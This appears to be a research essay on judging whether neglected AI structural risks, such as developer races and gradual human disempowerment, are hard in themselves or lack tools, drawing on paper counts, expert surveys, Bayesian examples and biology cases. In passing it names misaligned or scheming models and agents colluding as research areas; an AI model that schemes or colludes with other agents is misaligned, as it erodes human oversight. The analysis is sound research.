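Technical researchers sometimes state in their papers that they are leaving a problem to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the governance of interacting agents a pressing challenge, but leaves aside the broader systemic risk from agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that political and institutional measures must accompany technical work. This division of labour is sensible if others do the work left to them. Jan Kulveit, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously.

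### Who works on what

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in one category. They put 31 under better use of human feedback in training and 19 under interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model. No papers went under multi-agent safety, which covers risks from interactions between AI systems.

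The count of zero is partly due to how the researchers searched. They took papers from company websites and from a preprint server, but included a preprint only if its title contained certain safety terms and its first author worked at one of the companies. This excluded DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of scenarios that test cooperation among several agents, and they warn that the zero understates the companies' work. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's (2024) forum post about the count, found that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. The count also covered only research on misuse and accidents, so it had no category for papers about races between developers.

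There were no papers on control either. Control means techniques that stop a model doing harm even if it is misaligned. A company can apply them to its own models without anyone else's agreement, so the features that might make structural problems hard cannot explain the lack of papers on control, but a topic can also have no papers simply because it is new.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report a larger count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies and six American universities, and 1,178 of these dealt with safety or reliability. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to areas where deployed systems could do harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers on these areas made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'.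 After adjusting for shared authorship, they found only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers on behavioural issues such as persuasion and flattery, and none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

These are mostly risks that one company's product could create on its own. The study had no search terms for competition between developers or for the loss of human influence, so it is better evidence about research on deployed AI than about structural risk.

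*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) groups papers that connect or contrast AI safety and AI ethics by theme. The rarest theme, with six papers, was that individually safe systems may be unsafe together. But in each group of papers it compares, roughly one in seven discussed how race incentives make safety a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party gains by leaving it to others. These papers largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be credible and enforceable. People do therefore study races between developers, although few may be working on ways to stop them.

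### What the counts cannot show

A paper appears only after someone has picked a topic, got results and decided to publish. If researchers work on a problem for six months and give up, the published record looks the same as if they had never started. Companies also keep some safety research private to avoid helping competitors or attackers.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that the gaps they found result from commercial incentives and from a preoccupation with existential risk that leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. They also say that outside researchers lack data because companies don't share their logs of how people use deployed systems.

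Their numbers don't show how much each cause contributes. If commercial incentives explained most of the gap, universities should be doing far more of this research than companies, but the difference between 6% and 4% is small. Academics also lack the logs, though, which could be holding their share down. A company could test this by opening its logs to outsiders. A surge of academic papers would show how much the missing data had mattered.

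The logs that researchers lack already exist, but companies have legal and commercial reasons to keep them private. A larger research budget would not change those reasons, so a field can be tool-limited without needing more money.

To find out why few people work on a problem, an estimator has to look at rejected grant applications and abandoned projects, and ask researchers why they left or never started. The timing of new arrivals can also help. If people arrive soon after a dataset appears, the lack of data was probably keeping them out. If they arrive soon after a funder announces grants and then use methods that had been available for years, they were probably short of money.

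### Doubts about gradual disempowerment

In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours lists four reasons someone might not find the problem pressing. Advanced AI may help people solve it by default, if humanity avoids the other risks from AI. AI systems that aren't actively scheming may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. There may be no good solutions. Finally, a future in which humans have lost control may be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. 80,000 Hours itself thinks that the problem is potentially very important, that the best interventions are unclear, and that more people should study it.

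Of the four reasons, only a lack of good solutions concerns tractability. The other three lower the problem's importance. For example, if later AI would remove 80% of the expected harm anyway, work done now can affect only the remaining 20%, however tractable that part is. An estimator who asks researchers whether the problem is worth working on will hear "no" in all four cases, and may wrongly record low tractability.

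*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a version of the argument about importance. It accepts that AI could concentrate power in relatively few hands, but finds little reason to think everyone would be disempowered. A few dozen people would control the leading companies and states. If their AI systems did what they wanted, it's unclear why they would compete so hard that they lost power too.

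Kulveit wrote his post after a year and a half of conversations about the argument, and he thinks many people avoid engaging with it. When he says automation could reduce people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says a state that no longer needs their labour may neglect them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he says culture may drift as well, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable, but all these systems would be becoming less dependent on people at the same time, and as each weakened, it would put more strain on the others. He also describes a "flinch", in which people turn to a more familiar form of AI risk instead of disagreeing.

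He argues against leaving the problem to future AI because companies and governments are likely to build the most capable systems. By the time superintelligent AI exists, he says, weaker AI will already have made people less relevant to those institutions, which will affect whose interests the new systems serve. He allows that future AI might still solve the problem by thinking better than we do. He also thinks incentives partly explain why so few people work on it, since AI companies gain little from engaging with the argument and a subject that crosses several disciplines is hard to pitch in a grant proposal.

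Kulveit's account is weak evidence about why the field is small, because he is describing his own conversations about his own theory and says he doesn't know what is really going on. Commenters on the post had more ordinary explanations. One had read the executive summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped. Another still found the paper hard after 20 to 30 minutes, and thought most readers would not bother because so much work of this kind is bad. A third said other threats seemed more obviously real and more "shovel-ready". Someone else said that even people who like an idea rarely have time to work on it.

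Another commenter comes close to making the charge of circularity. They had many ideas for technical alignment but none for gradual disempowerment, and noticed that this gave them an impulse to dismiss the second problem. But a new dataset might not have given them any ideas for it.

### The case that structural problems are hard in themselves

Suppose structural-risk researchers had every dataset and simulator they could ask for. There are good reasons to think they would still struggle.

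A developer that finds a better way to make its models behave can use it immediately and may profit from it. Delaney and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. A developer can't fix a race between developers in the same way, because if it alone tests for longer, it just falls behind.

Many parties would therefore have to keep acting against their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues point out that limiting AI's influence often means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more people gain by evading the limits. If only some countries accept such limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. The authors expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps.

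Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, the citizens have money again, but the state now has economic leverage over them.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out five conditions for a coordination failure, argues that AI development meets all of them to an extreme degree, and concludes that governing AI would take more than successful arms control did. It considers ending the race by merging all development of transformative AI into one global project, but accepts that this might be worse than the race because the project could then hold power permanently. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, similarly says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solutions to gradual disempowerment and finds all the known options horrible.

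Experiments are also hard to run. A researcher can train a small model 50 times with slight changes and compare the results, but nobody can rerun the French economy with and without a tax on AI revenue. The effects may take years to appear, and by then the damage could be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues add that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people, and that nobody has a compelling picture of success. A simulator might not help much, because all the data for calibrating it come from societies that needed human labour.

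The expert survey gives this view some support. Even with pragmatic mitigations in place, the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for the centralisation of power, and for inequality and unemployment. But they also put it above 10% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, which are a misuse risk, so they did not single out structural risks as especially hard to reduce.

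I think the argument from conflicting interests is the strongest of these, but it doesn't apply equally to every structural risk. Suppose two developers each decide whether to run an extra month of tests. If both test, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one launches early, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both launch early, each gets 2. Launching early gives a higher payoff whatever the other developer does, so both do it and each gets 2 instead of 4. Even perfect monitoring of each other's testing would not change this by itself.

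Now suppose research shows that launching early also endangers the developer, lowering its payoff by 1.5. Launching alone then has a payoff of 3.5, which is less than the 4 from testing together, and launching together has a payoff of 0.5. Each developer would now test if it could trust the other to test, so monitoring becomes useful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* includes proof that advanced AI endangers even the winner in its list of things that could make racing less attractive. If the danger falls on the public instead, the developers' payoffs stay the same, and research won't change what they do unless a law makes them pay for the harm.

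An estimator can ask whether the parties would hold back if they could verify that the others were doing the same. If so, the missing tool might be a way to verify it; otherwise, the problem is probably hard in itself. The inability to rerun a society is a less decisive obstacle, since central banks and public health agencies also have to act under that limit.

### How much an empty field should change an estimate

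Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Suppose an estimator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a problem is hard in itself and 0.5 that it is only tool-limited. She then learns that almost nobody works on it. If the problem is hard, she thinks the field would be this empty with probability 0.9. If it is only tool-limited, she puts the figure at 0.6, because people also avoid work they have no means of doing. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. The probability that the problem is hard becomes

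(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6

The empty field has raised her estimate that the problem is hard only from 50% to 60%, because it was likely under both explanations. To reach 90% on this evidence alone, she would have to think an empty field nine times as likely if the problem is hard as if it is tool-limited. She could believe, for instance, that only one tool-limited problem in ten would be this neglected, but few people who dismiss an empty field as hopeless would defend that number.

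Next she learns that several well-equipped teams tried to solve the problem and failed, which she considers four times more likely if the problem is hard than if it is not. Her probability of 0.6 that it is hard equals odds of 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by four gives 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86. A few documented failures by capable teams are much stronger evidence that the problem is hard than the lack of people working on it.

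This works only if the teams were well equipped. If they had no usable data, she might expect them to fail with probability 0.95 on a hard problem and 0.9 on a tool-limited one. Their failure would then raise her probability that the problem is hard only from 0.6 to about 0.61.

She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The field may be empty because those teams failed and told their colleagues. If that is the only reason it's empty, she should update on the failures alone, which takes her from 0.5 to 0.8.

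Finally, suppose she adds a third explanation to "hard" and "tool-limited", that employers and journals don't reward the work, and gives each a prior of one third. If the field would be empty with probability 0.8 under the new explanation, finding it empty raises the chance that the problem is hard from 33% to only 39%. The chance that it is tool-limited falls to 26%, so on these numbers an empty field is also slight evidence against the critics' preferred explanation.

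### When a problem can claim to be tool-limited

The charge of circularity may seem to apply too widely. Antigravity also has no benchmark or testbed, and its enthusiasts could blame their lack of progress on that. If advocates of every neglected problem can say that only a lack of tools is holding it back, that explanation doesn't help someone choose between the problems.

The objection succeeds against anyone who says only that tools are missing. Supporters of the claim should name the missing tool and say what progress should follow from it, preferably by a stated date. Kulveit and colleagues propose one suitable measure, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. A supporter could predict that, within three years of getting this figure for a few hundred companies, researchers will be able to tell whether rules requiring human oversight keep people in charge or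 just have them sign off on what the AI decided. If researchers still can't tell by then, the claim has lost support.

The same paper calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a society of people and AI systems. This research may be worth funding, but the proposal doesn't identify a missing tool, and it would be hard to tell when researchers had succeeded.

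Suppose the estimator still puts the probability that the problem is hard at 0.6. She thinks the predicted progress has a 0.5 chance of occurring if the problem is tool-limited and a 0.1 chance if it is hard. If the progress occurs, her probability that the problem is hard falls to 0.23. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 0.73. The lack of progress changes her estimate less because she thought it had a 0.5 chance even if the problem was tool-limited. An advocate who was nearly certain that a tool-limited problem would yield progress would have to revise more if none occurred.

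The tool must also be less than a full solution. An enforceable treaty might itself end a race between developers, so calling it a missing tool only restates the problem. A way for outsiders to check whether a company ran the tests it promised would count as a tool, because developers and governments would still have to decide what to do with the results.

People who say a problem is hard in itself should be equally specific, since anyone can say that about a problem nobody has tried to solve. The argument about evasion is specific enough because it implies that companies will comply less with human-oversight rules as the profits from ignoring them grow. Researchers could check that with the same data on corporate decisions.

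## Using expert ratings of tractability

An estimator who knows little about a field will usually ask people who know more. This is a problem for structural risk, since most people who know a field well chose to work in it, presumably because they thought they could make progress. Some fields also have almost nobody to ask.

### How the 2025 survey worked

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 responded. The lead author and two co-authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers.

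Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20 broad ones. For each area in those categories, they read a short description and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Respondents could also answer "don't know" or skip an area. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get what they call its promise, and ranked the areas by it.

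These scores measure agreement, not the share of a problem that would be solved, so someone who expects $10 million to solve 2% of a problem and someone who expects it to solve 40% could both tick "agree". The question is also about a fixed sum, so respondents should already have allowed for how crowded the field is. Multiplying the promise score by a neglectedness score therefore counts crowding twice.

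The word "measurable" matters most for a tool-limited problem. Researchers in a field without measures can make progress and still be unable to demonstrate it. A respondent who reads the statement literally should then disagree with it, unless she thinks building the first measure would count. Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas deal with evaluation, detection or monitoring, while several areas of deep learning theory rank at the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a preference for practical work, but some of the pattern may come from the wording, since people who build evaluations produce measurable results almost by definition.

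### How existing effort shaped the results

A low-profile problem could have been excluded at several stages before anyone rated it. O'Brien and colleagues based their initial list largely on a 2024 review of challenges in the safety of large language models, and about 15 experts helped them revise it. They kept only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, and left governance and sociotechnical research for future surveys. That is a reasonable way to keep a survey manageable, but it meant nobody rated the tractability of slowing a race between developers, or of preserving citizens' influence over a state that no longer needs their labour.

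O'Brien and colleagues first invited lead authors of key papers in each area, an approach that cannot reach anyone in a field without papers. To compensate, they searched the literature for more experts, asked specialists to suggest names, and wrote to another 45 people when some categories drew few answers. These steps could find overlooked experts in the areas on the list, but could not help with problems missing from it.

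Respondents then rated the fields they said they knew, which probably included their own. They answered anonymously, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. If they did, they didn't do so in every field. The ten people who rated the use of AI feedback to train other AI systems gave it only 2.8 for tractability on average. Twelve people rated the building of AI architectures that researchers can formally verify, and the variance of their tractability scores was almost 3, so many of them chose answers near opposite ends of the five-point scale. Perhaps the people working on that approach rated it highly and those working on other approaches in the same category did not.

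The ranking also excludes 29 of the 105 areas, because fewer than three people had rated them on at least one of the two questions. Among them is "methods for mitigating power concentration in AI", probably the area on the list closest to gradual disempowerment. Every area under fairness and every area under privacy was excluded too, although those are large, established fields, so missing ratings reflect who answered the survey more than how many people work on a problem. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, and 7%, or three people, gave public policy or governance. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence for the circularity charge that neglect leads to missing ratings, which lead to more neglect.

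### High scores for research on interacting agents

Research on interacting AI agents received high ratings in the survey. We would expect low ratings if technical researchers dismissed structural problems for lack of tools.

| Area of multi-agent research | Importance | Tractability | People who rated tractability | Rank by promise, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 | 7 |
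| Security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6 | 8 |
| Safety and emergent functionality | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 | 11 |
| Transparency and communication | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 | 16 |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 4.43 | 3.80 | 5 | 17 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 4.33 | 3.83 | 6 | 18 |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that all six areas finished in the top 30. Their ranking also takes importance into account, but by tractability alone the six are all in the top 24. They average about 4.0 for tractability, compared with about 3.5 for all the areas in the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years, as part of a set of projects costing less than $10 million. That advice is their own inference, since none of the six descriptions that respondents read mentions a testbed.

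Very few experts rated each area. O'Brien and colleagues give the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.00 in their tables and 4.14 in their text. The first figure is almost certainly right, because only it produces the promise score they report. That average and the published variance of 0.40 fit only one set of six answers: one 5, four 4s and one 3. If a seventh person had answered 2, the average would have dropped to 3.7. The six were not a random sample of experts, but even if they had been, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.3 to 4.7, which includes the average for all areas.

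Respondents chose whole categories and then rated the areas inside them, so roughly the same seven people probably produced all six high scores. The scores are therefore not six separate pieces of evidence.

The scores also cover only part of structural risk. The descriptions include problems such as agents colluding, failures spreading through a network of agents, and a few malicious agents destabilising a larger group. A laboratory can study all of these with software it runs itself. The argument that structural problems are inherently hard applies mainly to problems involving competing companies or a parliament, which a laboratory cannot control in the same way.

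The survey has a separate category for mechanism design, the design of rules that make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested parties. The area of the same name scored 3.5 for tractability, about average, and only 2.8 for importance. A neighbouring area, on getting agents to reward one another for cooperating, scored 3.75 for tractability and 3.0 for importance. Only four people rated the tractability of each area. On this evidence, research on incentives ranked low because respondents doubted its importance.

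### Risk under two scenarios

The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues is much larger, and its list of risks includes races and power. It is a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe under business as usual, with no further AI-specific safeguards, and with pragmatic mitigations. The gap between the two estimates looks like a tractability score.

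| Risk | Experts claiming relevant expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |

For multi-agent risks, Saeri and colleagues show the gap only in a chart. Their text implies that the chance of catastrophe with mitigations is between 5% and 10%.

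The share removed is a fairer comparison than the raw gap because a high starting figure doesn't inflate it. It also stays the same if experts exaggerate both chances by the same factor. This could matter because Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. By this measure, competitive dynamics falls the most of any risk in the table and power centralisation the least. Both are structural risks, so an average for "structural risk" would have hidden the difference. The ordering is uncertain, though, because the 95% intervals for the two starting figures are wide and overlap almost completely.

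Tractability depends on what an improvement costs, so even the share removed does not measure it. Suppose the efforts the experts imagined for power centralisation would cost $100 billion and those for competitive dynamics $1 billion. Competitive dynamics would then be far more tractable than the table suggests, but if the costs were reversed, it could easily be the less tractable of the two. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario brief because they feared a stated budget would mean little even to experts, and they accept that different experts may have pictured different policies. They also suggest that some of the fall may reflect mitigations already under way, which would leave less for a new funder to add.

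The problem is deeper for competitive dynamics, because the scenario assumes that organisations and governments make an effort, and the difficulty of a race is getting them to do so when their rivals might not. An expert could believe that a race would become much less dangerous if everyone took sensible precautions, but that no amount of research would persuade everyone to take them. She would report a large gap and, if asked, a tractability near zero.

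Saeri and colleagues write that their study leaves tractability "untouched". But the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts a set of expert comments under a heading about the "tractability of the most severe harms". An estimator who read only this summary could think the experts had rated tractability.

Those comments are still useful. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and those advantages reinforce themselves. The expert doubted that technical measures alone could reverse this. An estimator can check that argument by looking at who captures the profits from AI and whether the leading companies keep their lead. A score alone, or a comment that nobody has made progress yet, would give her no such argument to check.

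### A company's ratings of shared tools

Ratings from AI security are more directly relevant to tools. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* announces a paper by the company, the research organisation RAND and other co-authors. More than 20 experts from AI companies, wider industry, government and academia gave input. According to the announcement, the most cost-effective priorities are foundational: shared resources, protocols for assessing security, and practices for responding to incidents. Irregular adds that the field lacks common tools of this kind.

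This is Irregular's study of its own field. The company works on AI security with laboratories, businesses and governments, and could benefit if funders adopt the agenda. Security is also mostly about stopping attackers, which is easier to agree on than a limit every competitor would like to escape.

Even so, the pattern is plausible, because many people can reuse a shared protocol, so its cost per user is low. But the most cost-effective projects are not necessarily the most important. Irregular says that the most important priorities tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and that many of them are also among the hardest to carry out. Similarly, a benchmark for competition between developers could be the best available use of $1 million and still leave most of that competition in place.

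Respondents to the 2025 survey also rated access control and interface hardening, which restricts who can reach a model's internal parameters, much higher for importance (4.75) than for tractability (2.75). O'Brien and colleagues concluded that areas like this probably need larger programmes lasting several years. They took the low tractability score to mean that $10 million is too little, not that the area shouldn't be funded.

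### Insiders and outsiders

Multi-agent research got its high scores from people who said they knew the subject. The circularity charge is about everyone else, including funders and the much larger number of researchers who work on single models. The survey weakens the claim that technical experts in general dismiss these problems, but can't refute it, because hardly any of the people accused of dismissing them rated those areas.

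Insiders have a reason to overrate their field, since they may want the $10 million. But even honest ratings can give a misleading average. Suppose 20 researchers try a problem. After a year, 14 conclude that it is hopeless and leave, and the six who remain think it is going well. If those who left would rate it 2 and those who stayed would rate it 4, a survey of people still in the field gives an average of 4.0, while a survey of everyone who tried gives 2.6. The six may be right, if they stayed because they found an approach that the others had missed, but their ratings alone can't show whether they did.

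Outsiders, by contrast, may rate a field too low because they tend to judge it by whether they can think of a good project in it. The commenter who had plenty of ideas for technical alignment but none for gradual disempowerment is an example. Such a person may give a score of 2 mainly because they don't know where they would start. But some outsiders know something the insiders don't. A competition economist who has watched companies evade industry agreements for 20 years might have good reasons to give a low rating to a voluntary pact between AI developers.

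Averaging the two groups' ratings doesn't remove the bias, because their errors may differ in size. If insiders average 4.1 and outsiders 2.5, the true figure could be near either number or outside that range.

The Delphi study gives some indication of how much the choice of respondents can affect a ranking. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate severity only for risks they claimed to know, but let all the experts pick three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 20th of 24 by severity and eighth among the top concerns. Power centralisation was near the top on both questions, and 23.5% of all the experts picked it as a top concern. This is only a hint, because the two questions differ in more than who answered them and neither is about tractability, but it suggests that an estimator should find out whose answers produced a ranking before using it.

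She can also try to correct for both biases. She can ask people who left the field why they left, and ask people with the right skills but no stake in the funding, such as economists who study competition, whether the proposed methods would work. She can then show insiders and outsiders each other's reasons and ask both for new ratings, as in a Delphi study. If outsiders raise their ratings after reading about a method they hadn't heard of, ignorance explains part of their pessimism. If insiders lower theirs after reading why others left, selection had probably inflated the original scores. For future surveys, O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking respondents to report their own fields, which would at least show how far the groups disagree.

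### Asking better questions

Suppose an estimator wants ratings for one problem, AI developers cutting safety tests short because a rival might launch first. She thinks the missing tool may be a way for outsiders to verify that a company ran the tests it promised. She could ask each expert:

1. Research on this problem receives an extra $10 million over the next three years, and researchers have only the tools that exist today. What is the chance that, as a result, at least three leading developers will be running longer tests at the end of that time?
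2. What would the chance be if a reliable verification system already existed and had cost the field nothing?
3. What is the chance that a competent team could build such a system within two years for $5 million?
4. What are your reasons? Have you worked on this problem, and if you stopped, why?

Answers of 5% to the first question and 30% to the second would support the claim that the problem is tool-limited. Answers of 5% and 6% would suggest that something other than the missing tool is limiting progress. If the answers were 30% and 35%, researchers could make progress now without the tool. The third question matters because almost any problem looks tractable to raters who are allowed to assume a perfect tool that nobody knows how to build.

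If the second question is worded so that respondents imagine a verification system existing in 2029, they may infer that governments had taken the problem seriously by then, and raise their answers for that reason. It is safer to ask them to imagine that a donor hands over the finished system tomorrow and that nothing else changes.

People who answer both versions in a row can also guess that she expects the second number to be higher. A large survey could avoid this by giving each version to a random half of the respondents. With six respondents, only three would answer each version, and one unusual person could account for the whole difference. In a field that small, she should ask everyone both questions and rely more on the reasons they give than on the exact size of the difference.

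It also helps to ask experts about more than one sum of money. An expert who gives a 1% chance of success for $1 million, 3% for $10 million and 40% for $100 million expects a slow start, with small sums achieving little and larger ones much more. One who answers 1%, 2% and 3% thinks the problem is hard in itself, or that the field lacks something other than money. A survey that asks only about $10 million would get nearly the same answer from both.

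When she publishes the results, she should state how many people she invited for each problem, how many answered, how many said "don't know", and how many of the raters work on it. A problem with too few ratings should appear in the main table, marked "unknown". O'Brien and colleagues list their 29 excluded areas in an appendix, so a funder who looks only at the ranking won't see that power concentration was on the original list. A blank is also easy to mistake for a low score, especially if someone copies the table into a spreadsheet that treats empty cells as zero.

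Someone who has to decide about an unrated problem can test her decision against the lowest and highest tractability scores that rated areas received, which were 2.3 and 4.3 in the 2025 survey. If she would make the same decision with either score, the missing rating doesn't matter much. Otherwise, she can interview ten more people, which costs very little compared with a $10 million grant.

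## Estimating what new research tools change, from cases in other sciences

An estimator can compare an expert's guess that a new tool would transform their field with what happened in fields that got one. The best records come from biology, where researchers got good tools for some genes and proteins but not for others of the same kind, and where the number of papers on each is known.

### Receptors with and without probes

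Nuclear receptors are proteins that turn genes on or off. Many do so when a small molecule such as a hormone attaches to them. Humans have 48, about 30 of which were discovered in the mid-1990s. Researchers called these orphans because nobody knew what they did or which natural molecules activated them. Drug companies were excited about the whole group because several older receptors were already drug targets.

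The companies tried to make a chemical probe for every receptor. A probe is a small molecule that switches a particular protein on or off, so researchers can see what changes in cells or animals. The attempts worked for some receptors and not others, which created a rough natural experiment. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) counted the papers that mentioned each receptor. In 2009, the 19 receptors mentioned in the most papers all had chemical probes, but only 2 of the other 29 had a high-quality probe that anybody could buy.

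Nobody had a reason beforehand to rank the orphans in the order that emerged. At first, researchers were drawn to orphans that had a genetic link to a disease or whose absence had striking effects in mice. In the longer run, they published more on the orphans that had good probes. Eight orphans had become major research topics by 2009, and the only feature Isserlin and colleagues knew them to share was that a good probe for each was on sale.

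Merely having a probe made much less difference. Chemists had published probes for many of the neglected receptors too, but these worked poorly in cells, did not get far enough into an animal's body, or were not for sale. Someone counting published tools would therefore have missed most of the difference between popular and neglected receptors.

Isserlin and colleagues say that they cannot separate causation from correlation, but they give three reasons for suspecting that the probes caused the interest. The number of papers on a receptor tended to rise when a probe came out. The paper introducing the first probe was usually among the most cited for that receptor. Of the 12 most cited papers on the whole family, two introduced a probe and the other ten used one. The third reason is rather weak, because people who study a popular receptor will use whatever tools exist for it.

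Since the companies tried to make probes for all the receptors, which receptors got probes probably did not depend only on which were already popular. But a receptor that readily binds small molecules may also have biology that is easier to work out, in which case it would have attracted more papers even without a probe. Timothy Willson, one of the paper's authors, had helped develop probes for some of the neglected receptors, and the paper recommends funding more such tools.

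The effect also had limits. The six most studied receptors of 1999 accounted for 71% of the family's papers that year and 72% in 2009. Two of the six were orphans that had quickly become heavily studied, so new entrants could reach the top group, but over the next decade the other 42 receptors together accounted for less than a third of the papers.

### A map without tools

A cheaper way to help a neglected field is to list what it has neglected. Biologists did this in 2002, soon after the draft of the human genome, when they published a complete catalogue of the 518 human kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins. If researchers had been ignoring most kinases because they didn't know about them, the catalogue should have spread the work more evenly.

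It had little effect. The 50 most studied kinases accounted for 84% of the papers up to 2002, 77% from 2003 to 2008, and still 74% in 2009, when the 300 least studied accounted for 5%. Three obscure kinases did become popular, all after geneticists linked them to human disease. Isserlin and colleagues found a similar pattern among ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes. Few channels had selective probes, and researchers concentrated on those with links to disease.

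A taxonomy of structural risks is this kind of map, and this evidence suggests it would do little to change who works on them. The disease links suggest that something other than a tool could, such as a well-documented disaster that investigators traced to competition between developers. One such disaster might bring in more researchers than a taxonomy would.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues extended the question to nearly all human genes. They described each gene by 430 chemical, physical and biological features, such as its length and how much protein cells make from it, and trained a model to predict how many papers it had. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using just 15 features worked almost as well (0.61). Earlier researchers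 had suspected all 15 of making a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87.

This fits the idea that people study what they have the means to study. But Stoeger and colleagues also found that research habits had not changed as the means improved. Twenty-seven percent of genes had never been examined in a full publication, yet for 83% of those, researchers had already published data that could help in planning experiments. The team concluded that the old obstacles would no longer prevent detailed work on these genes.

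They also looked at US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants for exploratory research, which do not require preliminary data. If that requirement kept researchers on familiar genes, these grants should have gone to work on a wider range. Instead, the grants closely reproduced the usual imbalance, in which 5% of genes account for half of the papers. This weakens the case for blaming the neglect of structural risk on funders who demand early results.

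### Where researchers drop the neglected genes

Modern experiments can test thousands of genes at once, so they often turn up neglected ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies of gene activity, which had found significant changes in 18,295 genes. The studies' titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of these genes, and those 161 were much better known than the rest. Later papers citing the studies did not correct the imbalance much.

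Titles are short, so a gene's absence from one does not prove that nobody followed it up. Still, the experimenters had evidence about less familiar genes and wrote about more familiar ones. They may have feared that a paper on an obscure gene would get few citations. Yet Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001 papers on less studied genes have typically received more citations, although they did not find this for the large-scale experiments.

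Richardson and colleagues then tested 45 proposed reasons for choosing one gene over another. Among the yes-or-no factors, the best predictor was whether researchers could order a plasmid for the gene, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with it. This may not be further evidence that tools attract research, because Richardson and colleagues suspect that laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study, so a gene's popularity may come before its plasmid. The receptor study is less open to this problem because the companies had tried to make probes for the whole family.

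The pandemic was another test, with unusual urgency and plenty of money. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers still ignored genes that genome-wide experiments had connected to the disease, unless those genes were already well studied. The paper appeared early in the pandemic, too soon to know whether researchers would return to the neglected genes later.

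### Programmes that built tools on purpose

NIH has tried the remedy directly in its Illuminating the Druggable Genome programme, which concentrated on neglected members of three protein families that are common drug targets. NIH budgeted $25.5 million for a pilot phase from 2014 and $71 million for a second phase that ran until 2023, according to a presentation by the programme's coordinator (Sharma, 2024, *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program*). The money paid for reagents, a public database called Pharos, and 98 small grants to outside researchers.

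By early 2024 the small grants had supported work on more than 120 neglected proteins and produced over 60 papers. In one project, researchers found that the kinase RIOK3 plays a part in inflammation. They then worked with a company to develop it as a drug target for a form of lupus, and now have molecules that bind to it strongly. This is progress on one protein, but it is still a long way from a treatment.

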